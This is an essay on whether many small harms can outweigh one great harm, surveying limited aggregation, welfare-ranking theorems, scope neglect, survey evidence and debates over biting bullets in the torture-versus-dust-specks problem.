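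The same figures produce a cycle, as Norcross had pointed out about views of this kind. Four paralyses outweigh one death, and forty broken legs, at 160, outweigh four paralyses. But one death outweighs any number of broken legs, because broken legs don't count against it.

Norcross thinks this has a strange consequence. Suppose all three rescues are possible and, since each is worse than one of the others, you may choose any of them. You set off to save the one life. Then a tree blocks the road to the people with broken legs, whom you weren't going to help anyway. Only two rescues remain, and you must now turn round and save the four from paralysis.

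David Lefkowitz replied that a possible death gives us a reason to ignore the broken legs from the start, which leaves only two rescues to consider. Kelleher objects that the possible paralysis seems to give us a reason to consider the broken legs. He thinks it is better to accept Norcross's consequence and deny that it is strange. Suppose that Anne always beats Bill at Scrabble, Bill always beats Clara, and Clara always beats Anne. You have promised to bet on their three-way final, and since no choice is best, you draw Anne's name from a hat. Then the organisers disqualify Bill. Nobody would find it odd that you must now bet on Clara.

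Kelleher concludes that cycles can occur in what one ought to choose. A rule for acts can make the right choice depend on which options are available, so it need not obey the logic of "better than", which compares outcomes regardless of what else might have happened. This answers the charge of inconsistency well, but it doesn't help with Tomlin's case, where there are only ever two options. It is also available only to people who treat limited aggregation as a rule about acts. Anyone who uses Voorhoeve's rule to show that torture is a worse outcome than any number of specks would need to defend a cycle in "worse than" itself.

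*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* considers how bad the outcome is when a googol people each wait a few extra minutes for a show because the stage manager was chatting and forgot to call the conductor. If it is enormously bad, our intuitions about many small harms are badly wrong, so we shouldn't rely on them when we say that a life outweighs any number of delays. If it is hardly bad at all, the delays apparently don't add up even when nothing serious competes with them, and the paper finds no reason why other harms should. A defender of limited aggregation could coherently take the first option and say that the delay is a very bad outcome, but that we still mustn't let anyone die to prevent it, though this concedes the outweighing claim.

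Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, separates the question of which outcomes are better from the question of what we ought to do. On his view, the best account of which outcomes are better may well aggregate fully, and we should usually bring about the best outcome. The exception is that when one person has much more at stake than anyone whose interests conflict with hers, we ought to help her. Liao and Lim reply with a case like Tomlin's. Rüger would save one person from death rather than a million from broken legs. But if we add ten people facing paralysis to the first group and one to the second, the dying person no longer has much more at stake than each person on the other side. The exception no longer applies, so his view implies that we should save the second group, even though we added ten times as many people to the first.

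Zhang's solution is to let the weakest claims offset one another before we consider stronger ones. In Tomlin's case, the broken legs on the two sides then cancel out, and we still save the four from paralysis. Zhang also ignores claims that have no bearing on the strongest ones. If we can either save Ann's life or save Bob's and cure someone else's sore throat, the sore throat gives us no reason to choose Bob over Ann.

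Joe Horton, a critic of limited aggregation, devised a harder case. We can save one person from death or a million from broken legs, and we should save the life. Then four people facing paralysis are added to each group. The million broken legs easily outweigh the four paralyses in the first group. That leaves one death against the four paralyses in the second group, which outweigh it, so we should now save the second group. Zhang accepts this switch, on the grounds that people with broken legs have a complaint if we ignore them when the competing harm is paralysis, even though they had none when we ignored them to save a life.

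This is less bizarre than Tomlin's result, because the broken legs can be weighed against the harms to the people added to the first group. But it creates a problem for anyone who wants to protect the torture victim. If we add to both sides enough people at each level of harm between a dust speck and torture, the specks could seemingly offset the mildest of those harms on the victim's side. The same harms on the other side would then be free to offset the next level, and so on up to the torture, so that the side with the specks would win.

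### A fixed threshold

Liao and Lim avoid these reversals by drawing one fixed line. Claims above it all count against one another, but no claim below it counts against any claim above it. In their example, the line separates what people need for the basic activities of a good life, such as having close relationships, gaining knowledge and playing, from everything else. Death, paralysis and the loss of a limb are above the line, while liver spots, grazes and broken fingernails are below it. A headache could be on either side, depending on whether it comes from a brain tumour or from eating ice cream too fast.

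Enough people at risk of losing both legs can now outweigh a death, but no number of people with liver spots can. Adding the same number of people with liver spots to both groups never changes the result. The view also avoids cycles, because whether a harm counts doesn't depend on the harms on the other side.

The obvious difficulty is with harms close to the line. If a one-inch cut is just above it and a 0.9-inch cut is just below, we must spare one person the longer cut rather than spare any number of people the shorter one. Liao and Lim answer that the cuts can't be so similar. If the longer one is above the line, it must do something that the shorter one doesn't, such as damage a muscle that the person needs to move around. They add that the line may be fuzzy, as there is no exact point at which orange becomes red.

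The first answer works for some injuries but is hard to believe for every series. Paralysis that lasts almost long enough to disrupt someone's life is very much like paralysis that lasts a second longer. Utilitarians who accept lexical priority also have to put a break between two nearly identical harms somewhere in the spectrum, although Liao and Lim need the break only for duties and stay neutral about which outcomes are worse. Calling the line fuzzy doesn't help here, just as it didn't with unbearable pain.

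Liao and Lim say that we are permitted, but never required, to satisfy claims below the line. They consider the alternative of requiring us to satisfy the greatest number of these minor claims when nothing more serious is at stake. But then, if two lives were also at stake, one on each side, a few liver spots could decide which person dies, unless the extra lives changed how the liver spots compare. Their view avoids this problem, but it lets us prevent liver spots in five people when we could have prevented them in ten. It also implies that someone who could spare 3^^^3 people a dust speck by waving a wand would have no duty to do so. Many people who would save the torture victim rather than prevent the specks would still expect someone with the wand to wave it.

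### Approved steps that leave everyone worse off

Economists have studied a similar conflict in rules for ranking distributions of well-being. Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, ask whether tiny gains to enough well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off person. Someone who thinks that no number of specks is as bad as the torture will want to say no.

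They show that this answer is very demanding if we also accept replication invariance, the principle that copying two populations the same number of times doesn't change which is better. Suppose that a gain of 10 to one poor person is always worth a loss of 1 to every rich person. Take a world with one poor person and a million rich people, and copy it 50,000 times. Give one poor person 10 and take 1 from every rich person, then share the gain equally among all 50,000 poor people. After fifty rounds of this, each poor person has gained 0.01 and each rich person has lost 50. If sharing the gains equally doesn't make things worse, the overall change is acceptable, and by replication invariance it is acceptable in the original world too. So a gain of 0.01 to one person is worth a loss of 50 to each of a million others, as long as they remain rich.

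Fleurbaey and Tungodden conclude that we would have to accept maximin, the rule that a distribution is better if its worst-off person is better off. Under maximin, the torture is worse than any number of specks, but two equally bad tortures are no worse than one. Leximin corrects this by comparing the second worst-off people if the worst-off are equally badly off, then the third, and so on. But under leximin it is still better to spare the victim one second of fifty years of torture, even if everyone else must then have migraines for life, provided that their lives remain better than the victim's. In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne look for something between this absolute priority for the worst off and utilitarianism, which gives them no priority.

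One might hope to find it by rejecting replication invariance. Sakamoto (2023), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Satisfy the Principles*, proves that this isn't enough. He shows that three modest principles conflict without any copying. With illustrative numbers and a poverty line at 80, they are:

1. *Non-aggregation.* If someone gains 10 and is still no higher than the poverty line, while any number of people lose 1 each and stay at or above the line, the result is at least as good as before.
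2. *Aggregation.* If one person loses 2 and at least three others gain 5 each, the result is at least as good as before.
3. *Weak Pareto.* If everyone is better off in one outcome than in another, it is better.

Six poor people start at 20 and 108 rich people at 100. In each of six rounds, a different poor person gains 10 and every rich person loses 1. By the first principle, no round makes things worse. Each poor person then loses 2 six times, and with each loss a new group of three rich people gains 5 each. After all 36 losses, each of the 108 rich people has gained exactly once. By the second principle, none of these steps makes things worse either.

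| | Each poor person | Each rich person |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 100 |
| After the six rounds | 30 | 94 |
| At the end | 18 | 99 |

Transitivity implies that the end is at least as good as the start. But the poor are 2 lower and the rich are 1 lower at the end, so weak Pareto implies that the start was better. The principles therefore contradict each other.

Sakamoto's theorem uses a weaker version of the first principle, which applies only if the person who gains is still the worst off afterwards, or tied for worst off. In this example, only the sixth round meets that condition. But the weaker principle is enough if we start with one poor person at 20 and 93 rich people at 100. The poor person gains 10 six times, reaching 80, while the rich each fall to 94. He then loses 2 thirty-one times, and each time three different rich people gain 5. He ends at 18 and they end at 99, as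 before.

The contradiction arises because the first principle leaves out how the small losses accumulate. Each loss is only 1, but every rich person suffers six of them and gets back only 5. Parfit's argument about extra years and extra minutes of life has the same structure. Anyone who keeps the first principle has to say that no fixed number of people is always enough to make up for a poor person's small loss.

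### Letting shares count instead of numbers

Sakamoto responds by changing the second principle to require gains for a certain share of the population. If the share is half, at least 57 of the 114 people must gain 5 whenever a poor person loses 2. Over 36 losses, that makes at least 2,052 gains of 5, or an average of 19 for each rich person. The rich then finish at about 189 instead of 99, so the contradiction disappears.

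One ranking that satisfies the revised principles gives half its weight to the total amount by which people fall below the poverty line and half to everyone's average well-being. On the scale of the earlier sections, a speck lowers a person's well-being from 100 to 99.999 and the torture lowers it from 100 to 0. If everyone gets a speck, the average falls by 0.001, however many people there are, and this counts for 0.0005. The torture leaves its victim 80 below the poverty line, which counts for 40, so no number of specks in the eyes of well-off people will outweigh it.

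But misery below the line still adds up. A speck in the eye of someone who is already poor counts for about 0.0005, so about 80,000 such specks are as bad as the torture. Sakamoto has a different worry, that large enough gains to everyone else could still justify one person's misery, as they do in Omelas.

Geometric rank weights prevent even specks in the eyes of the poor from adding up to a torture. They order people from worst off to best off and give each person a fixed fraction of the weight of the one before. If the fraction is a half, the worst-off person has a weight of 1, the next ½, the next ¼, and so on. However many people there are, the weights never add up to 2. If everyone starts at 100, specks for all of them lower the weighted total by less than

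0.001 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 0.002

while the torture lowers it by 100. Fleurbaey and Tungodden gave a ranking of this sort as an example of how to combine some aggregation with some non-aggregation.

The drawback is that the weights soon fall to almost nothing for people who are not near the bottom. Sakamoto shows that such rankings violate even the principle about shares once the population is large enough. The problem remains even if the weights decline slowly. Suppose each person counts for only about 1 per cent less than the person ranked just below, in a population of a million people who are all at 100. Raising 999,000 of them to 300 would not make up for lowering one person to 90.

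Copying the population can also reverse a judgement. Suppose an island has two inhabitants, one at 10 and the other at 100, and a new policy would lower the first to 8 and raise the second to 110. With weights of 1 and ½, the total rises from 60 to 63, so the policy is an improvement. If three such islands, with no contact between them, all adopt the policy, the three poor people have weights of 1, ½ and ¼, and the three rich people have ⅛, 1/16 and 1/32. The total then falls from about 39.4 to 38.1, so the policy makes things worse even though its effect on each island is the same as before.

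## Whether intuitions about very large numbers can be trusted

Limited aggregation, fixed thresholds and rank weights all have strange results. People accept these results mainly because it seems so clear that no number of dust specks could be as bad as fifty years of torture. Some philosophers think we should distrust this intuition, because nobody can imagine the numbers involved.

### Numbers that nobody can picture

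In *Weighing Lives* (2004), Broome warned against trusting anyone's intuitions about very large numbers, however good their philosophy. He thought that even the numbers he was discussing, tens of billions of people, were "beyond intuition". People could once build bridges by eye, he observed, because they had long experience with wood and stone. When they started to span wide rivers with steel and concrete, their intuition failed and they needed engineering theory. Broome thinks we need theory for very large numbers too.

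Huemer argues that beyond a certain size, all large numbers feel much the same to us. He tells a joke about a man who panics when an astronomer says that the sun will burn out in five billion years. When the astronomer repeats the figure, the man is relieved, because he thought he had heard "five million". According to Huemer, when we compare two worlds, our feelings depend heavily on how well off people are on average, but hardly at all on the number of people once it is large. Someone thinking about the dust specks may picture only a crowd of people blinking, which is far fewer people than the example involves.

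His example of how badly people compound small quantities is a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times. Most people guess that the result would be less than a hundred feet thick, but it would be about 18 million miles thick.

The paper example shows how badly people can underestimate a total. But someone who says that no number of specks would outweigh torture may not be estimating a total. She may think that specks never add up to anything comparable with torture, and we have no way of measuring badness that could prove her wrong.

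It is also unclear which theory we should rely on. Engineers could see which bridges stayed up. Suppose one moral theory gives n specks a badness of n, and another gives them a badness of

n/(1 + n/10^15)

For a thousand specks, the theories differ by about one part in a trillion, so we can't use intuitions about small cases to tell them apart. But enough specks would outweigh any finite harm on the first theory, while their total badness never reaches 10^15 on the second. We need some other reason to choose between them, such as the objection that on the second theory a speck matters less if strangers have specks too.

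Huemer's most useful suggestion is to shrink the large item instead of trying to imagine an enormous number of small ones. Rachels thought that no amount of mild pleasure was as good as fifty years of ecstasy. Huemer replaces the fifty years with one second, which many people would give up for a thousand years of mild pleasure. Similarly, many people who are certain that fifty years of torture is worse than any number of dust specks would be less certain about one second of torture. If they decide that one second isn't worse, they can't think that the intensity of torture alone makes it worse than any number of specks. They could still say that a long torture is far worse than the same number of seconds of torture spread among different people.

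### The drowning birds

The best-known evidence on intuitions about large numbers comes from a survey by the economist William Desvousges and colleagues in the early 1990s. They told people that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered ponds of waste oil, and asked how much their households would pay to have the ponds covered. One group read that this would save 2,000 birds, a second 20,000, and a third 200,000. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88. The number of birds made almost no difference, a pattern psychologists call scope neglect.

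Later results were less extreme. In 1997 the economist Richard Carson reviewed surveys of this kind and found that in most of them people offered more for a larger benefit. But the amount offered usually grows by a much smaller proportion than the benefit does.

In *Against Large Number Scepticism*, Mogensen (2022) answers Broome and Huemer, and the more empirical arguments of Joshua Greene and Adam Cureton. He considers four kinds of evidence: the scope-neglect surveys, and findings that people become less sensitive to each additional death as the number of deaths rises, that the brain's basic systems for representing numbers are limited, and that a single victim moves people more than a group does. He concludes that none of it makes a convincing case for distrusting the intuition.

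The bird survey, at least, is weak evidence about moral judgment. Someone who offers $80 to save 2,000 birds would have to offer $8,000 to save 200,000 at the same rate, and few households would spend that much. The answers may reflect what people can afford or what they usually give to a good cause, so they don't show that anyone thought 200,000 deaths were no worse than 2,000. Each person saw only one figure, and anyone who saw all three would surely say that more deaths were worse.

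The survey also described the birds as a share of their population, and this may have affected people's answers, because the share was only about 2 per cent even for the largest number. Voorhoeve (2018), in *Balancing small against large burdens*, points out that some studies often cited as evidence of numbness to large numbers really show that people care about proportions. They value saving 1,000 people out of 2,000 more than saving 1,000 out of 10,000.

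Voorhoeve also asks what kind of insensitivity would explain the belief that no number of minor ailments outweighs a life. As with bounded aggregation, the total would have to seem to level off below the importance of the life. Research on the number sense suggests something different. Young children asked to place 3 on a line from 0 to 10 put it near the middle, which fits a roughly logarithmic scale, and logarithms have no upper limit. (Children of about ten put it in the right place.)

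Even on a logarithmic scale, 3^^^3 would be enormous, because its logarithm is about half the value of a tower of 3s one level shorter. So the sceptic has to rely on Huemer's stronger claim that the imagination stops registering increases. That claim is plausible as a description of mental pictures, but a person can know that her picture of the crowd is inadequate and still judge that no crowd would be large enough.

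There may also be a bias in the other direction. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* argues that people who are reasonably comfortable can't appreciate how bad extreme suffering is. If so, we underestimate the torture as well as the number of specks, and it is hard to say which mistake is larger. Correcting either mistake would change how many specks seem to be needed to outweigh the torture, but it wouldn't tell us whether any number is enough.

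### Pummer's extrapolation

Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, argues that the intuition has support even if nobody can imagine large numbers. His example compares two years of excruciating torture with very mild hangnail pains, each lasting a minute and each felt by a different person. He accepts that we can't imagine enormous numbers of hangnails, and asks how things would seem to us if we could. His main argument has two premises:

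1. We have good reason to believe that, if we could imagine any number of hangnail pains, it would still seem to us that no number of them was worse than the torture.
2. If so, we have a reason to believe that no number of them is worse.

The second premise treats the judgments of our better-informed selves as evidence about the truth. If only our limited imaginations make our intuitions untrustworthy, then evidence about what we would think without those limits is also evidence about the truth.

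Pummer supports the first premise by starting with numbers that we can imagine. A year of continuous hangnail pain contains about 525,000 one-minute pains. Two years of torture seem worse than 4 years' worth of hangnail pain, and also worse than 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 years' worth. We can imagine 128 years' worth by thinking of 128 people who each have a hangnail for a year. Dividing the same amount of pain among more people, with one minute for each, shouldn't make it seem any worse.

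Pummer argues that if some number of hangnails would seem worse than the torture, we should become less confident as we approach that number. But many of us are just as confident about 128 years as about four. He concludes that there is probably no such number.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that our confidence would fall noticeably. Suppose 300 trillion hangnails would seem worse than the torture. The largest case on Pummer's list contains about 67 million, less than a four-millionth of that. If an elephant stands on one side of a scale and the weight on the other side rises from 4 grams to 128, we will be no less confident that the elephant is heavier, but it doesn't follow that no number of grams outweighs an elephant. Pummer says we would presumably lose some confidence even if the crucial number were very large, but the loss could be far too small to notice.

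Pummer also considers extrapolating in the opposite direction. If 10,000 hangnail pains, or about a week's worth, seem worse than one second of torture, then 20,000 should be worse than two seconds, 30,000 worse than three, and so on, until enough hangnails are worse than two years of torture. He answers that many people lose confidence in these comparisons once the torture lasts for minutes or hours, well before the numbers become unimaginable. An hour of torture would correspond to 36 million hangnails, fewer than in his own longest case.

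That seems to be a fair description of how people react. But an hour of continuous torture may be much worse than 3,600 separate seconds of it, because the victim has time to despair. If so, people could lose confidence in the ratio of 10,000 to one and still think some higher ratio is right.

Pummer claims only that people who have the intuition, and whose confidence in it stays constant, have some reason to trust it. He doesn't say how strong this reason is compared with the arguments on the other side. But he does show that sceptics need more than doubts about the intuition, because such doubts don't support the opposite view. A sceptic who expects that we would accept the outweighing claim if we had better imaginations needs evidence for that too.

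### Whether the same doubts apply to Replacement

The spectrum argument uses huge numbers too. Replacement, the premise that a slightly milder harm to vastly more people is worse, may involve multiplying the number of victims by a googolplex. If we can't trust our intuitions about 3^^^3 specks, it seems unfair to trust them about a googolplex people exposed to hot water.

One answer is that the suspected bias works against Replacement. If we fail to appreciate large numbers, we underestimate how bad it is for so many people to suffer. Yet the larger group still seems worse off than the smaller one. Correcting the bias would strengthen that judgment and weaken the judgment that the torture is worse than the specks.

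A better answer is that the argument doesn't need large multipliers. It would be worse for two people to sit in water at 199.99 degrees than for one person to sit in water at 200. Suppose we accept this at every temperature, along with separability, so that the other victims make no difference to the comparison. Then we can go through any crowd, replacing each victim with two people in slightly cooler water, and each replacement makes things worse. After 10,000 rounds, one person at 200 degrees has become 2^10,000 people at 100 degrees, a number with 3,011 digits, but no judgment along the way involved more than three people. Scepticism about large numbers therefore doesn't threaten Replacement for anyone who accepts separability. Someone who rejects separability, as defenders of bounded aggregation do, may have to consider the crowds themselves.

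Replacement faces a different doubt, about whether judgments that compare similar harms can be trusted. *Similarity and the trustworthiness of distributive judgements* (Voorhoeve, Stefánsson and Wallace 2019) reports an experiment at University College London that tested whether people use a shortcut when choosing between options that differ in two ways. If the options look similar in one respect and different in the other, people who use the shortcut consider only the respect in which they look different.

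The 82 participants made 48 choices about which of two groups the National Health Service should treat. The health scale ran from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). In one choice, members of the first group would live at 0.95 without treatment and members of the second at 0.91. Suppose there are 30 people in the first group and 20 in the second. Because the harms look similar but the group sizes differ, the shortcut favours treating the 30. But the total gain from treating them is only 30 × 0.05 = 1.5, while treating the 20 gains 20 × 0.09 = 1.8 and helps people who are worse off. Utilitarians, prioritarians and followers of leximin would all treat the 20.

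Just over 40 per cent of the participants seemed to use the shortcut. Voorhoeve and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't trust people's judgments in cases that invite it. Every step of the spectrum argument is such a case, because the pains are nearly the same and the numbers of victims are very different. The shortcut can also produce circular preferences. A person who uses it could accept every step from torture to specks, then reject the conclusion because torture and specks don't look similar. This might explain why Rachels and Temkin found that combination of judgments so natural.

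However, the experiment does not justify dismissing Replacement. The shortcut misled people in the experiment because it favoured the group with less to gain in total. In the hot water case, the larger group suffers far more in total, so a utilitarian or a prioritarian reaches the same verdict without the shortcut. Comparing two people at 199.99 degrees with one at 200 is also easy enough to do without it. The experiment gives us a reason to check each step, and perhaps to give less weight to how obvious each step feels.

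### What people say when asked

Voorhoeve recounts that in 1990 a commission in Oregon ranked medical treatments by cost-effectiveness, and capping teeth came out ahead of surgery for fatal appendicitis. The state abandoned the ranking after a public outcry. People may have objected because they thought no number of capped teeth could matter as much as a life, or only because they thought the commission gave teeth too much weight.

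Kneer and Viehoff (2025), in *Partial Aggregation: What the People Think*, asked the question more directly. They recruited 127 Americans online and analysed the answers of the 77 who passed the checks. Participants read about a hospital that could afford one new operating room. It could treat ten patients every three months for fatal appendicitis, or a larger number for ganglion cysts, which are pea-sized bumps on the hand that hurt slightly once a month. Participants could say how many cyst patients would be enough for the hospital to treat them instead, or answer that no number would be enough. Other questions involved a bad knee and a benign growth that causes constant headaches.

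For 94 per cent of participants, no number of cysts was enough. Across all six comparisons between the four conditions, 58 per cent of participants aggregated in some but not others, 39 per cent never aggregated, and 3 per cent always did.

Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) surveyed a larger sample of 389 people in Britain, after exclusions. Participants first chose between curing 100 people of a fatal disease and curing 100 people of either paraplegia or a nail disease that causes slight discomfort. Those who chose to cure the fatal disease then said how many cures of the lesser condition would be equally good to fund. 71 per cent said that no number of nail cures would be enough, but only 13 per cent said this about paraplegia.

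| | Always aggregate | Sometimes | Never | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneer and Viehoff | 3% | 58% | 39% | – |
| Luptakova and Voorhoeve | 12% | 33% | 12% | 44% |

The last column consists mostly of people who gave equal priority to 100 deaths and 100 cases of paraplegia, although they had rated death as clearly worse. Some may have refused to make a painful choice. Others may share Taurek's view that if a person would be justified in putting their own interests first, a bystander may side with them. In both surveys, few people aggregated fully, and partial aggregation was the most common of the three consistent patterns.

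Some of the answers limit aggregation more than most philosophers who favour limits would want. In the American study, 56 per cent said that no number of patients with bad knees could take priority over ten with constant headaches, although the two conditions do not differ greatly in severity. These respondents may be expressing a general rule of treating the sickest first, or a dislike of trading patients against one another. They probably did not all consider numbers as large as a billion.

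Both surveys also asked what a hospital or health service should do, whereas the outweighing claim is about which outcome is worse. This difference in wording seems to matter a great deal. In an earlier study of 42 students, Peter Ubel and colleagues asked how many cured cysts would equal the benefit of saving ten people from appendicitis, and about 60 per cent gave a number. When Kneer and Viehoff used the same two conditions but asked what the doctor should choose, only 6 per cent gave one. The samples were small and different, but Voorhoeve reports that a much larger American study also found people far more willing to make such trade-offs when asked about benefits than when asked what to do. Many people may therefore agree that enough minor ailments add up to more than a death and still think that a doctor should save the life.

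Another experiment by Kneer and Viehoff suggests that large numbers don't fully explain why people are reluctant to count small harms. In the experiment, Sally has one dose of antidote and can save either of two women bitten by a cobra. If she saves the second, she can also give the woman's husband an aspirin for a mild headache. Of 109 participants, 55 per cent of those who read this version thought she should toss a coin, although saving the second woman would do slightly more good. When the husband faced a mild headache every week for life, only 22 per cent chose the coin. *Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs* (2026) reports a similar result from 309 people, 65 per cent of whom chose the coin when only one headache was at stake.

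This case involves only one headache, so nobody is failing to imagine a huge number. But people who think one headache is too trivial to deprive a woman of an equal chance might think differently about a billion headaches. Their answers also changed when the benefit grew, which suggests they give small benefits some weight.

Surveys like these can show that the intuition isn't limited to philosophers defending a theory. In the American study, people who enjoyed analytical thinking or knew more philosophy were no more willing to aggregate than anyone else. But if everyone finds large numbers hard to imagine, everyone could make the same mistake, so their agreement wouldn't show that the intuition is right.

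Voorhoeve's more flattering explanation of people's answers is that they share his test, and count a harm against a stranger's life only if a person may refuse to suffer it to save that life. He predicted that people's views about what they may refuse to sacrifice would match their views about which harms count. Kneer and Viehoff tested this with 138 people. About two-thirds said that no number of severed fingers could take priority over a life. If Voorhoeve is right, they should also think that a person must give up a finger to save someone from a burning building. Yet 41 per cent of them thought that a person had to accept only some lesser harm, and across all participants, views about sacrifice were barely related to views about which harms count. As Kneer and Viehoff note, this doesn't refute Voorhoeve's argument about which harms *should* count, since most people could be wrong about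 what they owe to strangers.

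## Biting the bullet and when it is justified

Surveys can show that most people refuse to let trivial harms outweigh a great one, but a philosopher who finds the opposing arguments convincing may decide that they are wrong. The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart was famous for responding to utilitarianism's hard cases this way. H. J. McCloskey objected to utilitarianism with the example of a sheriff who can prevent riots that would kill hundreds of people only by framing and executing an innocent man. Smart agreed that a utilitarian would have to approve of the execution if it had the best consequences, but he remained a utilitarian.

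Smart wasn't happy about it. The Non Sequitur, a philosophy blog, quotes him wondering whether he was a utilitarian after all. But he didn't think his opponents were any better off. He had argued (Smart 1956) that moral rules matter only as rules of thumb and as social institutions that a utilitarian has to take into account. In his half of *Utilitarianism For and Against*, he added that any system of rules that isn't based on human welfare must sometimes require people to cause avoidable misery. He attributed some people's attachment to such systems to "rule worship".

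Other philosophers turned Smart's name into a verb. *The Philosophical Lexicon* (Dennett and Lambert, 1978), a collection of joke definitions based on philosophers' names, defines "outsmart" as "to embrace the conclusion of one's opponent's reductio ad absurdum argument." In its example, someone boasts of outsmarting his critics by agreeing that it is sometimes just to hang an innocent man.

A *reductio ad absurdum* is an attempt to refute a view by deriving something absurd from it. If the absurdity is a contradiction, nobody can sensibly accept it. Almost everyone finds it very hard to believe that it can be just to hang an innocent man, or that enough specks are worse than a torture, but neither claim is a contradiction. As *One Man’s Modus Ponens* explains, when an argument is valid, we can accept the conclusion because we believe the premises, or reject a premise because we disbelieve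 the conclusion.

Defenders of any theory can outsmart an opponent. The Non Sequitur gives the example of Sasha Volokh, a libertarian who argued that it may be wrong to tax people to stop an asteroid from destroying the Earth. He thought that protecting people's rights could justify taxation, but an asteroid doesn't violate anybody's rights. He admitted that this made him uncomfortable. Utilitarians who admire Smart's consistency probably won't admire Volokh's, so consistency alone doesn't justify biting a bullet.

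### Revising principles and judgements together

The usual method for deciding what to give up comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who called its goal reflective equilibrium. Voorhoeve (2009), in *Can We Trust Our Intuitions?*, describes the method as working back and forth between judgements about particular cases and the principles we think govern them. We revise either where necessary, until they are consistent and some support or explain others.

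Someone might believe Replacement, Transitivity and the claim that no number of specks is as bad as the torture, which can't all be true. She could give up the claim about specks, and then ask whether the change fits her views on speed limits and small risks. Or she could give up Replacement, look for the point where it fails, and ask whether she can accept its failing there. Biting the bullet is one possible result of this method, and two careful people could use it and reach different conclusions.

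The economist Robin Hanson, one of the first people to choose the torture, argues in *Why health is not special* that the more error we expect in our moral intuitions, the simpler our moral principles should be. Similarly, scientists fitting a curve to unreliable measurements often prefer a smooth curve that misses some points to a wiggly one that passes through them all. Hanson says that favouring simpler principles might, but need not, lead us all the way to something like utilitarianism.

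Bentham's Bulldog also appeals to simplicity. He thinks we should assume by default that, of two sets of pains, the one with more pain is worse, just as enough specks of dust can be bigger than a mountain. We can check that the volume of dust adds up, but the dispute is about whether the badness of pain adds up in the same way. The simplicity of an answer makes it only somewhat more likely to be right.

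### What Yudkowsky meant by "shut up and multiply"

Yudkowsky's slogan, "shut up and multiply", comes at the end of an argument in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”* about how badly our feelings register quantities, though it sounds like an order to stop thinking. Two Israeli psychologists asked people to contribute to a life-saving treatment, either for one sick child or for a group of eight. The treatment cost the same in both cases, but people gave much more for the one child. Yudkowsky thinks this is because people feel more when they concentrate on one child. He rejects the conclusion that each child's recovery is worth less when other children recover too, because there are already billions of other children in the world, and nobody thinks they make this child's recovery less valuable.

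He also points out that such feelings lead to bad results when choices add up. If people will pay about as much to save 5,000 lives as to save 50,000, they might spend $20 on each of five projects that save 5,000 lives, when the same $100 could have paid for one project that saved 50,000. They would then save half as many people as they could have. Anyone who wants to save more lives has to multiply rather than rely on their feelings.

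These arguments compare lives with lives. They give good reasons to think that a million specks are worse than a thousand, but they don't show that enough specks can be as bad as torture. A utilitarian who gives preventing torture lexical priority over preventing specks can multiply as carefully as Yudkowsky does without concluding that specks can outweigh torture.

Yudkowsky has a separate argument against lexical priority, which draws on an observation by the computer scientist Peter Norvig about Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The first law forbids robots to harm a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. If that law had strict priority, the other two would never affect what a robot did, because some tiny risk to a human would always decide its action. Yudkowsky adds that thinking takes time and effort, so if torture had strict priority over specks, specks would never be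 worth thinking about. His argument is close to Huemer's argument from risk, and a defender of lexical priority can answer it only with some policy for ignoring small risks.

Bentham's Bulldog called it dishonest of Torres to report the result of this moral arithmetic without mentioning that there are strong arguments for it. Torres had some excuse, since Yudkowsky gave his reasons only in later posts. Torres may also be right that most philosophers would object. But anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and we can't learn from philosophers' disagreement which premise is false.

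### Whether principles deserve more trust than cases

Bentham's Bulldog argues that when a plausible principle conflicts with an intuition about a case, we should usually keep the principle, though he calls this a decent heuristic rather than an infallible rule. Suppose our intuitions about cases are right 90 per cent of the time. A true principle that applies to 100 cases will then seem wrong in about ten of them, so we should expect even true principles to have apparent counterexamples. We have no similar reason to expect a true judgement about a single case to conflict with a plausible principle.

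The average of ten apparent counterexamples doesn't depend on whether our mistakes are connected, but the chance of finding at least one does. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that a true principle will look right in all 100 cases is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. Suppose instead that there is a 10 per cent chance that some bias makes all 100 judgements wrong, and that otherwise we make no mistakes. The average is still ten, but nine times out of ten a true principle will have no apparent counterexamples. Our real mistakes are probably partly connected, since someone who misjudges one case about huge numbers is likely to misjudge others.

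False principles have apparent counterexamples too. If a principle is wrong in 20 of the 100 cases, we should expect it to look wrong in 18 of those and in 8 of the other 80, for a total of 26, which is noticeably more than ten. But if a principle is wrong in only one case, we should expect it to look wrong in about 10.8, which is too close to ten to distinguish by counting. A critic of the outweighing claim could say that Replacement is like this, true almost everywhere but false at one point between torture and specks.

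The 90 per cent may also be an average of very different figures. Suppose we are right 99 per cent of the time about 80 clear cases, but only 54 per cent of the time about 20 murky ones. A true principle will then look wrong in about nine of the murky cases and in fewer than one of the clear ones, so a counterexample from a clear case is much stronger evidence against a principle than one from a murky case.

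The argument is much weaker when our judgements are nearly certain. If we are right 999 times in 1,000, and our mistakes are independent, a true principle that covers 100 cases has less than a 10 per cent chance of looking wrong in any of them. Galan Tames (2018) gives the example of lying to the Nazis to save refugees. Hardly anyone who considers this case still believes that lying is always wrong. Someone equally sure about the torture and the specks could say that the 90 per cent figure doesn't apply to her. But whether it applies depends on how often judgements like hers are right, not on how sure she feels, and her judgement concerns numbers that nobody can picture.

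In *Is it Reasonable to “Rely on Intuitions” in Ethics?*, Harman (2015) defends using specific claims as counterexamples to general ones, and points out that specific claims can also support general ones. If a principle had no other support, it would be odd to trust it more than the specific claims that support it. As Lerner (2013) explains, Huemer thinks principles do have other support, because the mere fact that a principle seems true gives us some reason to believe it, on top of any other reasons we have.

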